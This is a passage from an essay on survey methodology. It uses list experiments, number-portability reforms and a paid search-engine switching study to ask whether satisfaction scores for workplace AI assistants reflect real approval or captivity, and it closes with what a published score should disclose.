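When the same researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, Putin's support was 63% to 69% from direct questions and 40% to 54% from lists. Fear of admitting opposition may not explain this gap, because *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) also reports similar gaps for politicians whom Russians had no obvious reason to be afraid of criticising. Support for the Cuban leader Fidel Castro was 56% from a direct question and 34% from a list. For the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev,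 the figures were 61% and 39%.

People apparently undercount when a list gets longer, which Frye and colleagues call artificial deflation. In June 2022, four months after the invasion of Ukraine, the direct question showed more support than the list did, by 21 points for Putin and 14 for Castro, the harmless comparison. The 7-point difference might reflect fear, but its margin of error is roughly 12 points either way. The researchers judged that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they couldn't rule out some dishonesty. They advise anyone who uses the method to test a harmless name as well.

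An employer could show half its staff a list of three services, such as the canteen, the helpdesk and the travel-booking system, and the other half the same list plus the AI assistant. Each person would say how many of the services they were happy with. The employer would need a lot of staff, because the Russian surveys had margins of error of around 10 points with about 1,600 people each. With 200 people, the margin would be nearly 30 points.

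Even a very large list experiment would detect only people whose answers differ from what they think. Someone who has really come to like the assistant will count it among the services they are happy with. The method can help measure survey effects, but it can't separate adaptation from endorsement.

### When leaving becomes easier

Governments sometimes make it easier for all customers in an industry to switch companies at the same time. Until November 2003, Americans who changed mobile phone companies had to give up their numbers. After that, they could keep them, which regulators call number portability. If the risk of losing their numbers had been keeping people with companies they disliked, the most disliked companies should then have lost customers.

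Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu (2025), in *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition*, found that this happened. AT&T, which had the lowest service quality of the companies they studied, lost an average of 4.2 percentage points of local market share, more than a fifth of its previous share. Verizon, which had the highest quality, gained 1.3 points. Both companies had cut their prices by just under 6%, so the shift doesn't seem to be due to Verizon becoming relatively cheaper.

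A satisfaction survey would still have been hard to interpret, because average prices fell by 5.4%, or about $130 over a two-year contract. If customers had been happier in 2004, nobody could have said how much of that came from being free to leave and how much from paying less. The reform also reached all the major markets at the same time, leaving no similar market without it for comparison.

A weak reform may barely make it easier to leave. Lyons (2006), in *Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability*, compared up to 38 countries and found that number portability increased switching and lowered prices only where companies had to transfer a number within five days. In Britain, a transfer originally took 25 days on average, and only 12% of the residential customers who changed company in the first two years kept their number. *Mobile number portability on customer switching behavior*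 surveyed people in South Korea who had changed company after the reform, and even they still thought the barriers were high. If few customers leave after a weak reform, that is poor evidence that the rest approve.

A comparable reform for AI assistants might require companies to export a user's conversation history in a form that rivals can read. An employer could run a better test than a government by allowing other assistants in one department at a time, in random order. The departments still waiting would show how opinions were changing without the new choice.

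### Paying people to try something else

The most direct test is to choose users at random and help them leave. Allcott and colleagues did this by offering Google users $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks. The $1 offer was enough to raise Bing's share of searches to 31%, so some people barely preferred Google. Others preferred it strongly, since about a quarter of searches still went to Google at $25.

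Two months after the experiment began, Bing had 22% of the searches by people who had received an offer, including those who had turned it down, compared with 2.5% in the group that only had to make a choice. Allcott and colleagues estimate that Bing's market share would rise from 11% to 24% if everyone knew how good it was, paid attention to the choice and could switch without effort. On that estimate, most Google users endorse it, but a sizeable minority use it out of inertia or unfamiliarity with Bing. The participants were online survey-takers, younger and better educated than most Americans, so the exact shares may not apply to everyone.

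Another part of the experiment shows why researchers should ask people to choose again at the end, since inertia can also keep people with the product they switched to. A separate group received $10 to make Bing their default for two days, with no reminder to change back. Among those who switched, Bing still had 46% of searches after two months. When the researchers asked some of the people who had kept it why, 38% said they wanted to, but 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

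A similar experiment could recruit 1,000 employees who are allowed to use only one AI assistant. A random half would get a subscription to a rival of their choice, permission to use it for the same work, and help moving their files and saved prompts. Three months later, all 1,000 would rate the original assistant on the same questionnaire. Because the offer was assigned at random, both halves should have had the same average opinion of the assistant before the offer, and the questionnaire should distort their answers in the same way. Any difference in their ratings should therefore come from being able to leave.

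Suppose each half contains three kinds of people, although the researchers couldn't tell who was who.

| Kind of user | Number in each half | Rating without the offer | Rating with the offer | What they do if offered a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the assistant anyway | 250 | 80 | 80 | All stay |
| Likes it because there is no choice | 150 | 70 | 50 | 100 leave, 50 stay |
| Dislikes it | 100 | 40 | 40 | All leave |
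| Everyone | 500 | 69 | 63 | 200 leave, 300 stay |

The average is 69 without the offer and 63 with it, so captivity had been adding 6 points to the score. If ratings typically fall 20 points from the average, the margin of error on that difference is about 2.5 points, small enough for the effect to be clear.

A company that surveyed only its remaining users would get the opposite result. Of the 300 people who stayed, 250 give the assistant 80 and 50 give it 50, for an average of 75. The average in the other half is 69, so the freedom to leave would appear to have made people 6 points happier with the product. This is the survivor effect, which arises because the survey omits the 200 people who left, who give the assistant 45 on average.

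The researchers would therefore have to follow up with people who no longer use the assistant and may not care about a survey on it. If everyone who stayed replied but only half of those who left did, the average would be 67.5, and most of the effect would disappear. In the study by Allcott and colleagues, only 1,461 of the 1,726 people who qualified for the analysis kept the tracking software installed until the end. Completion rates differed somewhat between the groups of Google users, but those who dropped out had initially rated the two search engines much as the others had.

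Some employees would ignore the offer, but a fair comparison with the half that got no offer must still include them, because people who choose to try a rival are probably less happy to begin with. If 300 of the 500 tried a rival and the offer made no difference to the other 200, the average effect on those who tried one would be −6 ÷ 0.6, or −10 points. Assuming no effect on the other 200 is risky, because just knowing that they can leave may change how people feel about staying, as it seemed to for the students who could swap their photographs.

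The average can also hide opposite reactions. Suppose the 100 people who dislike the assistant dislike it largely out of resentment, and would rate it 70 if they were free to leave. Both halves would then average 69, as if captivity had no effect, even though it was raising some ratings and lowering others. The number of people who left and the full spread of ratings would help reveal this. An outside organisation should also run the survey, since employees may feel grateful to an employer that has just bought them a subscription.

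Such an experiment would show how a few months of freedom affect people's ratings, but not what they would think of either assistant after several years. Of the people who actively chose to keep Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. Some of their new liking may therefore have been another adaptation, this time to Bing.

The experiment would also free only one person at a time. The translator who can't work without AI would gain little from a subscription to a different assistant, and if she were paid to stop using AI, she would lose her clients. Researchers would have to ask whether she would prefer that everyone in her trade stopped together, as they asked students about TikTok and Instagram.

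### What a published score should disclose

Few companies will run an experiment like this to support a press release. But they could publish enough about a satisfaction score for readers to judge how much captivity might have affected it. At a minimum, that would include:

- the exact question, the order of the answers and the formula for the score;
- whom the company surveyed, how many replied, and whether they included people who had stopped using the assistant;
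- how many respondents chose the assistant themselves, and how many got it through an employer, a school or another product;
- how many could use a different assistant for the same tasks, and how many had recently done so;
- how many would rather use no assistant at all;
- separate scores for people with and without a choice, and the number of people in each group.

Most of this would take only three or four extra survey questions. Suppose an assistant scores 74 overall. If three-quarters of its users are free to switch and give it 78, while the rest are captive and give it 62, its popularity doesn't depend on captivity. If instead three-quarters are captive and give it 78, while the rest are free to switch and give it 62, the overall score is still 74, but the evidence of approval is much weaker.
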